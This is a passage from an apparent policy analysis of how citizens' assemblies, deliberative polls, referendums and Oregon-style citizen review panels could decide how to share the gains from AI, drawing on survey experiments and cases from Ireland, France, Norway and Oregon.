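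The companies also have good arguments for taking part. They know the most about their costs, revenue forecasts and what their next models will be able to do, so an assembly that never questioned them would be guessing about the size of the gains. It would also be hard to defend taking someone's property without hearing from the owner. The companies' tools could make deliberation cheaper too. The Habermas Machine's developers see its greatest promise as "time-efficient, fair, and scalable" deliberation, which would help countries that can't afford an assembly like Norway's.

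They can add that manipulation would be bad for business. The basic income experiment partly supports this, because people noticed the bias and became less willing to use the chatbot. But this commercial pressure works best when users can switch to a rival. Assembly members have to use the moderating software their government has bought, so a dissatisfied member can complain or leave but can't choose another supplier.

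The companies' knowledge is a good reason to call them as witnesses, but not to let them write the remit or the briefing. Their tools are useful, but any competent supplier could provide them. An assembly on AI wealth could avoid the problem if its organisers ran a model themselves and published its instructions. They could use a model that anyone can download, although its training may still reflect the interests of the company that built it.

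### What an interested party would have to influence

| Mechanism | What an interested party would have to influence | What tests of safeguards have found |
|---|---|---|
| Open online consultation | The number and content of submissions | Detection tests caught nearly all autonomous AI agents, except one whose designer knew the tests |
| Online survey | The panel's members or the wording | The share of suspect respondents ranged from 6% to 41%, depending on the platform |
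| Referendum | The ballot text, or the opinions of a large number of voters | A warning halved the immediate effect of a persuasive chatbot |
| Deliberative poll | The briefing, the experts or the questionnaire | Neutral facilitators and private answers went with no detectable influence by facilitators in Tanzania |
| Citizens' assembly | The remit, the witnesses, the chair or a few members | Random assignment of leaders exposed their influence in São Tomé but did not prevent it |
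| Discussion moderated by AI | The model or its instructions | Comparison with human mediators found good statements but too much weight for minorities |

An open consultation is the easiest of these to distort, because an outsider can distort it without persuading anyone or getting help from the organisers. This makes it a poor way to measure support for an AI fund, though it can still collect ideas for an assembly to consider.

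An attempt to sway a referendum is hard to hide because it has to persuade hundreds of thousands of people. The ballot text is the weak point because a small group writes it before most voters have heard of the subject.

In a mini-public, far fewer people need to be influenced. Anyone who influenced most of the experts and reviewers behind Norway's panel could have shaped what all its members heard, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a Californian campaign. Lotteries and identity checks don't prevent this, because the organisers at risk aren't chosen by lottery. As with the remit, the most useful protection is probably to involve rival interests, who could jointly appoint the organisers and publish the names of the witnesses they turned down.

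Laws that make campaigns report their donors would not reveal a change in a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could periodically ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. For a vote on AI wealth, the auditors would need to start long before the question reached the ballot, so that they could compare earlier answers with those given during the campaign.

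## Whether non-participants accept the result, and what happens when an assembly feeds a referendum

A process can be free of manipulation and still fail if non-participants reject the result. In a decision on AI wealth, those people would include shareholders who lose money and workers who get less than they hoped. Researchers study acceptance by describing an imaginary decision to a survey sample, randomly varying who made it, and asking how fair it was. They concentrate on respondents who dislike the outcome, because people who get what they want tend to call any procedure fair.

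### How losers judge a decision on basic income

The most useful of these experiments for a decision on sharing wealth concerns basic income. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other benefits and raise taxes to cover the cost. Respondents said whether they supported the plan, then read that either parliament or a referendum had decided against their view. Some also read that a citizens' assembly had given its advice beforehand, either agreeing with the decision or siding with the respondent.

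The table gives the losers' average ratings from 0 to 10, calculated from the published regression results.

| Who decided | Assembly's advice | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | No assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | No assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |

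Holding a referendum increased acceptance more than holding an assembly. Averaged over all the versions, a referendum raised the fairness rating by 0.57 SD and an assembly by 0.27 SD. When parliament overruled the assembly, people on the losing side were about as willing to accept the decision as when no assembly had met. The difference in reaction when voters rather than politicians overruled the assembly was small enough to be chance, though the researchers had expected people to mind less when voters did. Most of the gains in acceptance came from people who distrust politicians, and an AI fund would need their support to last.

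The preference for referendums also appears outside Ireland. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, ran twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all twelve, people rated a process that involved citizens as fairer than a decision by representatives alone, even when they disliked the result.

The newest evidence is less favorable to assemblies. In *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, Graham (2026) asked 2,376 people about decisions on 42 policy issues and compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice. Advice from an assembly made a parliamentary decision seem more legitimate than no advice did, but advice from experts or written consultations had a larger effect. No kind of advice made a referendum seem more legitimate, which people already considered more legitimate than a parliamentary decision. People on the losing side thought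 better of a process that had included advice, but were no more willing to accept its outcome.

Graham's result for referendums may differ from the Irish one by less than it seems. In Ireland, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised the perceived fairness of a parliamentary decision by 1.2 points and that of a referendum by 0.6. So both studies are compatible with a small gain in perceived fairness, or none, from holding an assembly before a referendum. An assembly would have to be worth holding because it improves the proposal on the ballot or helps voters understand it, and neither experiment measured those effects.

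Polling was the only source of advice in Graham's experiment that lowered legitimacy. The abstract refers to ordinary polls, and people might judge a deliberative poll differently if they understood how it worked, but they would not learn that from a headline about "a poll on AI wealth".

### What outsiders want from a mini-public

Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland pairs of imaginary mini-publics whose features varied at random, and asked which they preferred. People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose one that made binding decisions than one that advised officials. They liked advice followed by a referendum about as much as advice alone. The public therefore leans slightly towards Lafont's view that being chosen by lottery gives members no authority over everyone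 else.

Respondents also preferred larger groups, random selection and recommendations with a clear majority. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose a group that mixed citizens with politicians than one of citizens alone. Including politicians would help a government monitor its assembly, but it would also bring the influence of their parties and donors into an assembly on AI wealth. Mini-publics were also more popular with respondents who agreed with their conclusions. Similarly, Pilet et al. (2023) found that support for citizens' assemblies in 15 Western European countries depended partly on whether people expected a result they would like.

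An assembly's representativeness matters a great deal to people who know about it. In late 2022, a second Irish experiment presented the same basic income plan to 1,308 people, again with an outcome they disliked. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 SD compared with a decision by parliament alone. The gain in fairness fell by half when the share of seats held by the respondent's opponents was 5 percentage points above their share of the population, and it disappeared at 20 points. Having too many graduates in the assembly also reduced the gain.

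Five points is a demanding standard. More than a third of purely random 100-person assemblies drawn from an evenly divided population would miss the true split by at least that much. A quota for opinion, like the one South Korea used for its pension panel, would remove this error with little extra effort.

An assembly's endorsement may also make a tax more popular. Survey experiments in two countries tested messages supporting a carbon tax from a mini-public, the government or an environmental group. The mini-public's endorsement had a significant effect in five of six tests, compared with two of twelve for messages from the government and the environmental group. A carbon tax costs most households money, so this is a harder test than a tax on a few companies. But respondents did not see an opposing campaign, which any tax on AI wealth would face.

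The experiments probably overstate what an assembly could achieve. Every respondent had just read about one, whereas Goldberg and colleagues found that 40% of the Irish, 45% of Finns and about half of Americans had never heard of mini-publics. If an assembly raises acceptance by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale among people who know of it, and half the country does, average acceptance rises by 0.2 points. The losers in the experiments also suffered no material loss. Someone whose retirement savings fell by $10,000 when the state took half the shares of AI companies might care much less about how the assembly's members were chosen.

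### Ireland's assemblies and its voters

In Ireland, the electorate has had the last word on some proposals from mini-publics. A Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair met from 2012 to 2014. A Citizens' Assembly then considered abortion, among other subjects, and another dealt with gender equality in 2020 and 2021. Six of the questions these bodies discussed went to a referendum in some form.

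| Referendum | Mini-public's position | Voted yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% in favour | 62% | 61% |
| Presidential candidates from age 21, 2015 | 50% for a lower age, 47% against | 27% | 61% |
| Ending the constitutional ban on abortion, 2018 | 64% for access without restriction as to reason | 66% | 64% |
| Removing the offence of blasphemy, 2018 | 61% in favour | 65% | 44% |
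| A wider definition of the family, 2024 | In favour | 32% | 44% |
| A new clause on care, 2024 | In favour of a stronger text | 26% | 44% |

The public had argued about marriage and abortion for decades, and campaigners could explain in a sentence whose lives would change. Polls showed a majority for same-sex marriage before the Convention met. The mini-publics may have done more to convince politicians that a vote was safe than to convince voters.

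The referendums on marriage and the presidential age limit make a good comparison because the same people voted on both on the same day. The Convention was almost evenly split on lowering the age limit, few people campaigned for it, and voters had little reason to think it would solve a problem. Most voters had barely considered the proposal, and high turnout did not help it.

For the 2024 referendums, the Irish government changed what the assembly on gender equality had asked for. The assembly wanted to replace a constitutional clause on women's duties in the home with one that obliged the state to take reasonable measures to support care, in the home and in the wider community. The government's text said only that the state would "strive to support" care within families. Some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak, while other critics thought the term "durable relationships" in the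 companion amendment was too vague. Voters rejected both amendments, although the main parties all recommended a yes vote. Because the government had changed the proposal, a voter could have agreed with the assembly and still voted no.

Low salience cannot fully explain why the two amendments failed in 2024, since the blasphemy amendment passed on about the same turnout. That amendment was easy to understand and would cost nobody anything. An AI dividend would also be easy to understand, but somebody would have to pay for it.

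None of the six votes was about money, and no industry stood to lose billions. Germann and colleagues also note that Irish governments did not take up other proposals, including one for fixed-term parliaments, so the referendums cover only the questions governments chose to put to voters. About two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that discussed abortion, and about half knew basic facts about it, such as that its members were chosen at random. Few countries could expect that much awareness of their first assembly on AI wealth.

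Waiting can also waste an assembly's work. In British Columbia, Canada, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004. The following year, 58% of voters backed it, just short of the 60% that the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% voted yes.

### What France promised

President Emmanuel Macron promised that proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The Convention's 150 members, chosen by lottery, met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted all but three. Before parliament had discussed it, he rejected a 4% levy on dividends paid by large companies, which he thought would discourage investment. This was the proposal closest to a tax on the gains from AI.

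According to a tally that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving 10% intact. When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording.

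France did pass a climate law that drew on the Convention, so the members had some influence, perhaps even a good amount by the usual standard. One paper in Pfeffer's (2026) dissertation on climate assemblies is titled *Citizens' assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate policy, but it's been rare*. But Macron had invited people to judge him by a much higher standard. Norway's commissioners promised little more than a reply, and the government's neglect of the panel caused no comparable row.

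It is harder to say whether the broken promise reduced the public's acceptance of the law. In the Irish experiment, people were no angrier when parliament overruled an assembly than when there had been no assembly, but nobody had promised those respondents anything. In Belgium, van Dijk and Lefevere found that ignoring a mini-public's advice could leave people thinking worse of the process than if no mini-public had met. A government that consults an assembly on AI wealth would be safer promising a step it controls, such as a vote in parliament by a fixed date, than to adopt proposals it has not yet seen.

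### A page in the voters' pamphlet

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 20 to 24 voters examines a measure already on the ballot and explains it to other voters. Organisers select the panel at random and balance it to reflect the state. Over three to five days, the members question campaigners from both sides and independent experts. They then write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. Oregonians vote by post, so the statement arrives at about the same time as the ballot paper.

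Gastil reports in *How a Citizens' Initiative Review Can Improve Elections* that between 51% and 54% of Oregon's voters knew of the Review from 2012 to 2016, and that about two fifths read its statement before voting. According to *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (2016), roughly two thirds of those who read the statements in the 2012 election found them helpful. Some survey respondents may have misremembered or exaggerated what they read, but no other mini-public in this comparison reached so large a share of its electorate.

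Voters learn from reading the statements. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, pooled experiments on 13 reviews in Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 registered voters. In each experiment, randomly chosen respondents read the panel's statement, and the rest read the official voter guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true. The share who were confident in a correct answer was higher among those who read the statement, by about 10 percentage points for white respondents and 7 for Hispanic respondents. Gains did not differ by education, sex, age or interest in politics.

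If two fifths of the electorate read the statement, and reading it raises the share who are sure of a given fact by 10 percentage points, about four more voters in every hundred will be sure of that fact. The true figure is probably lower. Some people in the control group had read nothing, so part of the gain may come from reading any summary at all, and the questions tested claims from the statements moments after people had read them. An earlier analysis of the same data, Gastil et al. (2023), found larger gains among people with more faith in deliberation, who are presumably also more likely to read the statement unprompted.

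A panel's informed view does not always decide the vote. In 2010 an Oregon panel considered Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes. In the panel's statement (Citizens' Initiative Review, 2021), critics of the measure pointed out that it would cost $238 million over ten years and could apply to teenagers who sent each other explicit pictures. Of the 24 panellists, 21 opposed the measure, but it passed with about 57% of the vote. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) found that reading the statement changed people's voting intentions in an online experiment, but a telephone survey of real voters gave mixed results.

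Measure 97, in 2016, is the closest the Review has come to considering a tax on AI companies. It would have raised $3 billion a year from companies with large sales in Oregon, and it was a forerunner of the 2024 measure that would have paid out the revenue as a dividend. Panellists spent four days on it, and several told Jefferson Public Radio (2018) that they had struggled. They endorsed it by 11 votes to 9. The minority argued that companies would pass the tax on to customers and that this would hit low earners hardest, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Citizen Panel Endorses Proposed $3 Billion Tax Increase* (2016).

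About 59% of voters then rejected the tax. *Measure 97, The $3 Billion Corporate Tax Increase, Goes Down* (Jaquiss, 2016) quotes one of them, who disliked that the money "wasn't tied to specific causes". The panel had only 20 members, so voters had no reason to treat its 11 to 9 vote as an endorsement, and the useful part of the page was the arguments on each side.

Swiss researchers have copied the Citizens' Initiative Review. In 2019, 20 residents of the city of Sion, chosen by lottery, wrote a statement on a national initiative for affordable housing, and organisers sent it to the city's voters. Heimann and Kübler's *Unveiling the impact of a Citizens' Initiative Review statement* reports that in a later trial, in the canton of Aargau, the statement improved voters' knowledge and encouraged them to look for the truth. Switzerland's official booklet already gives both sides' arguments,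 so a gain there would suggest that voters learn something from fellow citizens that the booklet does not teach them.

Lack of money limits the Review more than doubts about its quality do. Oregon put it into law but left donors to pay for it. That would be an obvious weakness if the measure concerned the wealth of potential donors. *Can Voters Trust Each Other?* (Gastil, 2022) proposes a cheaper online process that would produce the same kind of statement without a panel meeting, but would lose the identity checks that a meeting provides.

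### A combined design for the gains from AI

A government could also use all three mechanisms in sequence. In Germany, Robert Bosch Stiftung's *How a citizens' council could contribute to tax justice* suggests a deliberative poll or a privately organised assembly if parliament will not commission an assembly. For inheritance tax, it suggests combining expert talks with citizen participation.

Suppose a country of 60 million people is considering a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. At current prices the fund would be worth $600 billion and would pay out 5%, or $30 billion, a year.

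Before anyone deliberated, the legislature would pass a short law fixing the sequence of stages. The law would set the dates, name an independent body to run each stage, and require the assembly's options to go on the ballot in the assembly's own words unless a court found them unlawful. The evidence for this step comes from the French and Irish cases, where the government altered the proposals after the assemblies had ended. Drafting and passing the law might take six months. The low priority voters give AI is more likely to block this step than any other. When about 1% of voters call AI the top priority, few legislators will lose their seats for refusing to bind themselves, and the companies will have good reason to ask them to refuse. The best time to pass the law would be just after a shock, such as a wave of layoffs, or when a party wants credit for a popular idea.

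A deliberative poll would map opinion by having about 500 people deliberate for a weekend while a control group of similar size answered the same questions at home. Organisers would tell participants what each option would pay per person and randomly vary which alternative to a dividend they were shown. The events in Tanzania and Dallas are evidence that a weekend can change opinions. Recruitment, briefing materials and analysis would take about six months. Hardly any voters would hear of the poll, but that matters less here than at any other stage because the results would mainly be for the assembly's members. They would learn, for example, whether people stop supporting an equal dividend once they hear about displaced workers.

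**An assembly to draft the options.** Around 100 members would meet for six weekends, with quotas for income, wealth and opinion on the fund. The state's budget office would cost every draft, so that no option could promise more than $30 billion. The members might settle on these three:

- $500 a year for every resident.
- $250 for every resident, and $15,000 for each of a million people who have lost their jobs to AI.
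- No cash, and $30 billion more for health care and education.

There is good evidence that ordinary people can do this work. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared members of Austria's council on wealth with volunteers who had not won a seat and with a sample of the population. They found that members learned about the distribution of wealth by taking part, and that their agreement on the €1 million tax allowance was not just a result of who had volunteered. Taking part did not make members more active citizens or more confident of their influence. Participants in Germany's citizens' debate on tax needed only two weekends to set a rate for their levy, 10% spread over ten years, according to Mehr Demokratie (2025), a group that campaigns for direct democracy. Norway's panel left out the percentages that determined the cost, which shows why the budget office should attend.

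Recruitment and meetings would take about eight months. If the press ignored the assembly during that time, voters would first hear of its options when the government put them on the ballot, and would judge them by their opinion of the government. Local interviews with members helped a little in Norway. A televised final session might help more, as might requiring party leaders to answer members' questions in public.

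A two-part referendum would first ask whether to create the fund, then ask voters to rank the three ways of spending its returns. New Zealand asked similar questions in 2011: whether to keep its voting system, and which alternative people preferred if it changed. People who opposed the fund could still help decide who got the money. But a voter who wanted the fund only if it paid for hospitals would have to answer the first question without knowing the result of the second. The rankings could also produce a cycle, in which each option loses to another in a head-to-head comparison, so the law would have to set the counting method in advance.

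A three-month campaign would be enough if the options had been public since the assembly. Holding the vote on the day of a general election would raise referendum turnout, which was only 44% in Ireland in 2024, but the candidates would draw attention away from the fund. Voters who had heard little about the fund would probably vote no, as many undecided Californians seem to have done on the billionaire tax.

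**A citizens' statement for every voter.** About two months before the vote, a new panel of 24 people would spend four days on the ballot questions and write one page for the official booklet. Assembly members should not write it, because they would be reviewing their own proposals. The page would give the facts that most panellists thought voters needed, the best arguments for and against the fund, and the case for each way of spending the money. If the same share of voters read it as read Oregon's, three fifths would not see it. The state could also send it as a separate sheet with the ballot paper and have it read out on television and radio.

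The whole sequence would take about two years. In that time the value of AI companies could easily double or halve, so a voter who had been promised $500 might receive $250. The law should therefore set the share of the fund to be paid out instead of a dollar amount, and the statement should show the payment at half and at twice the current value.
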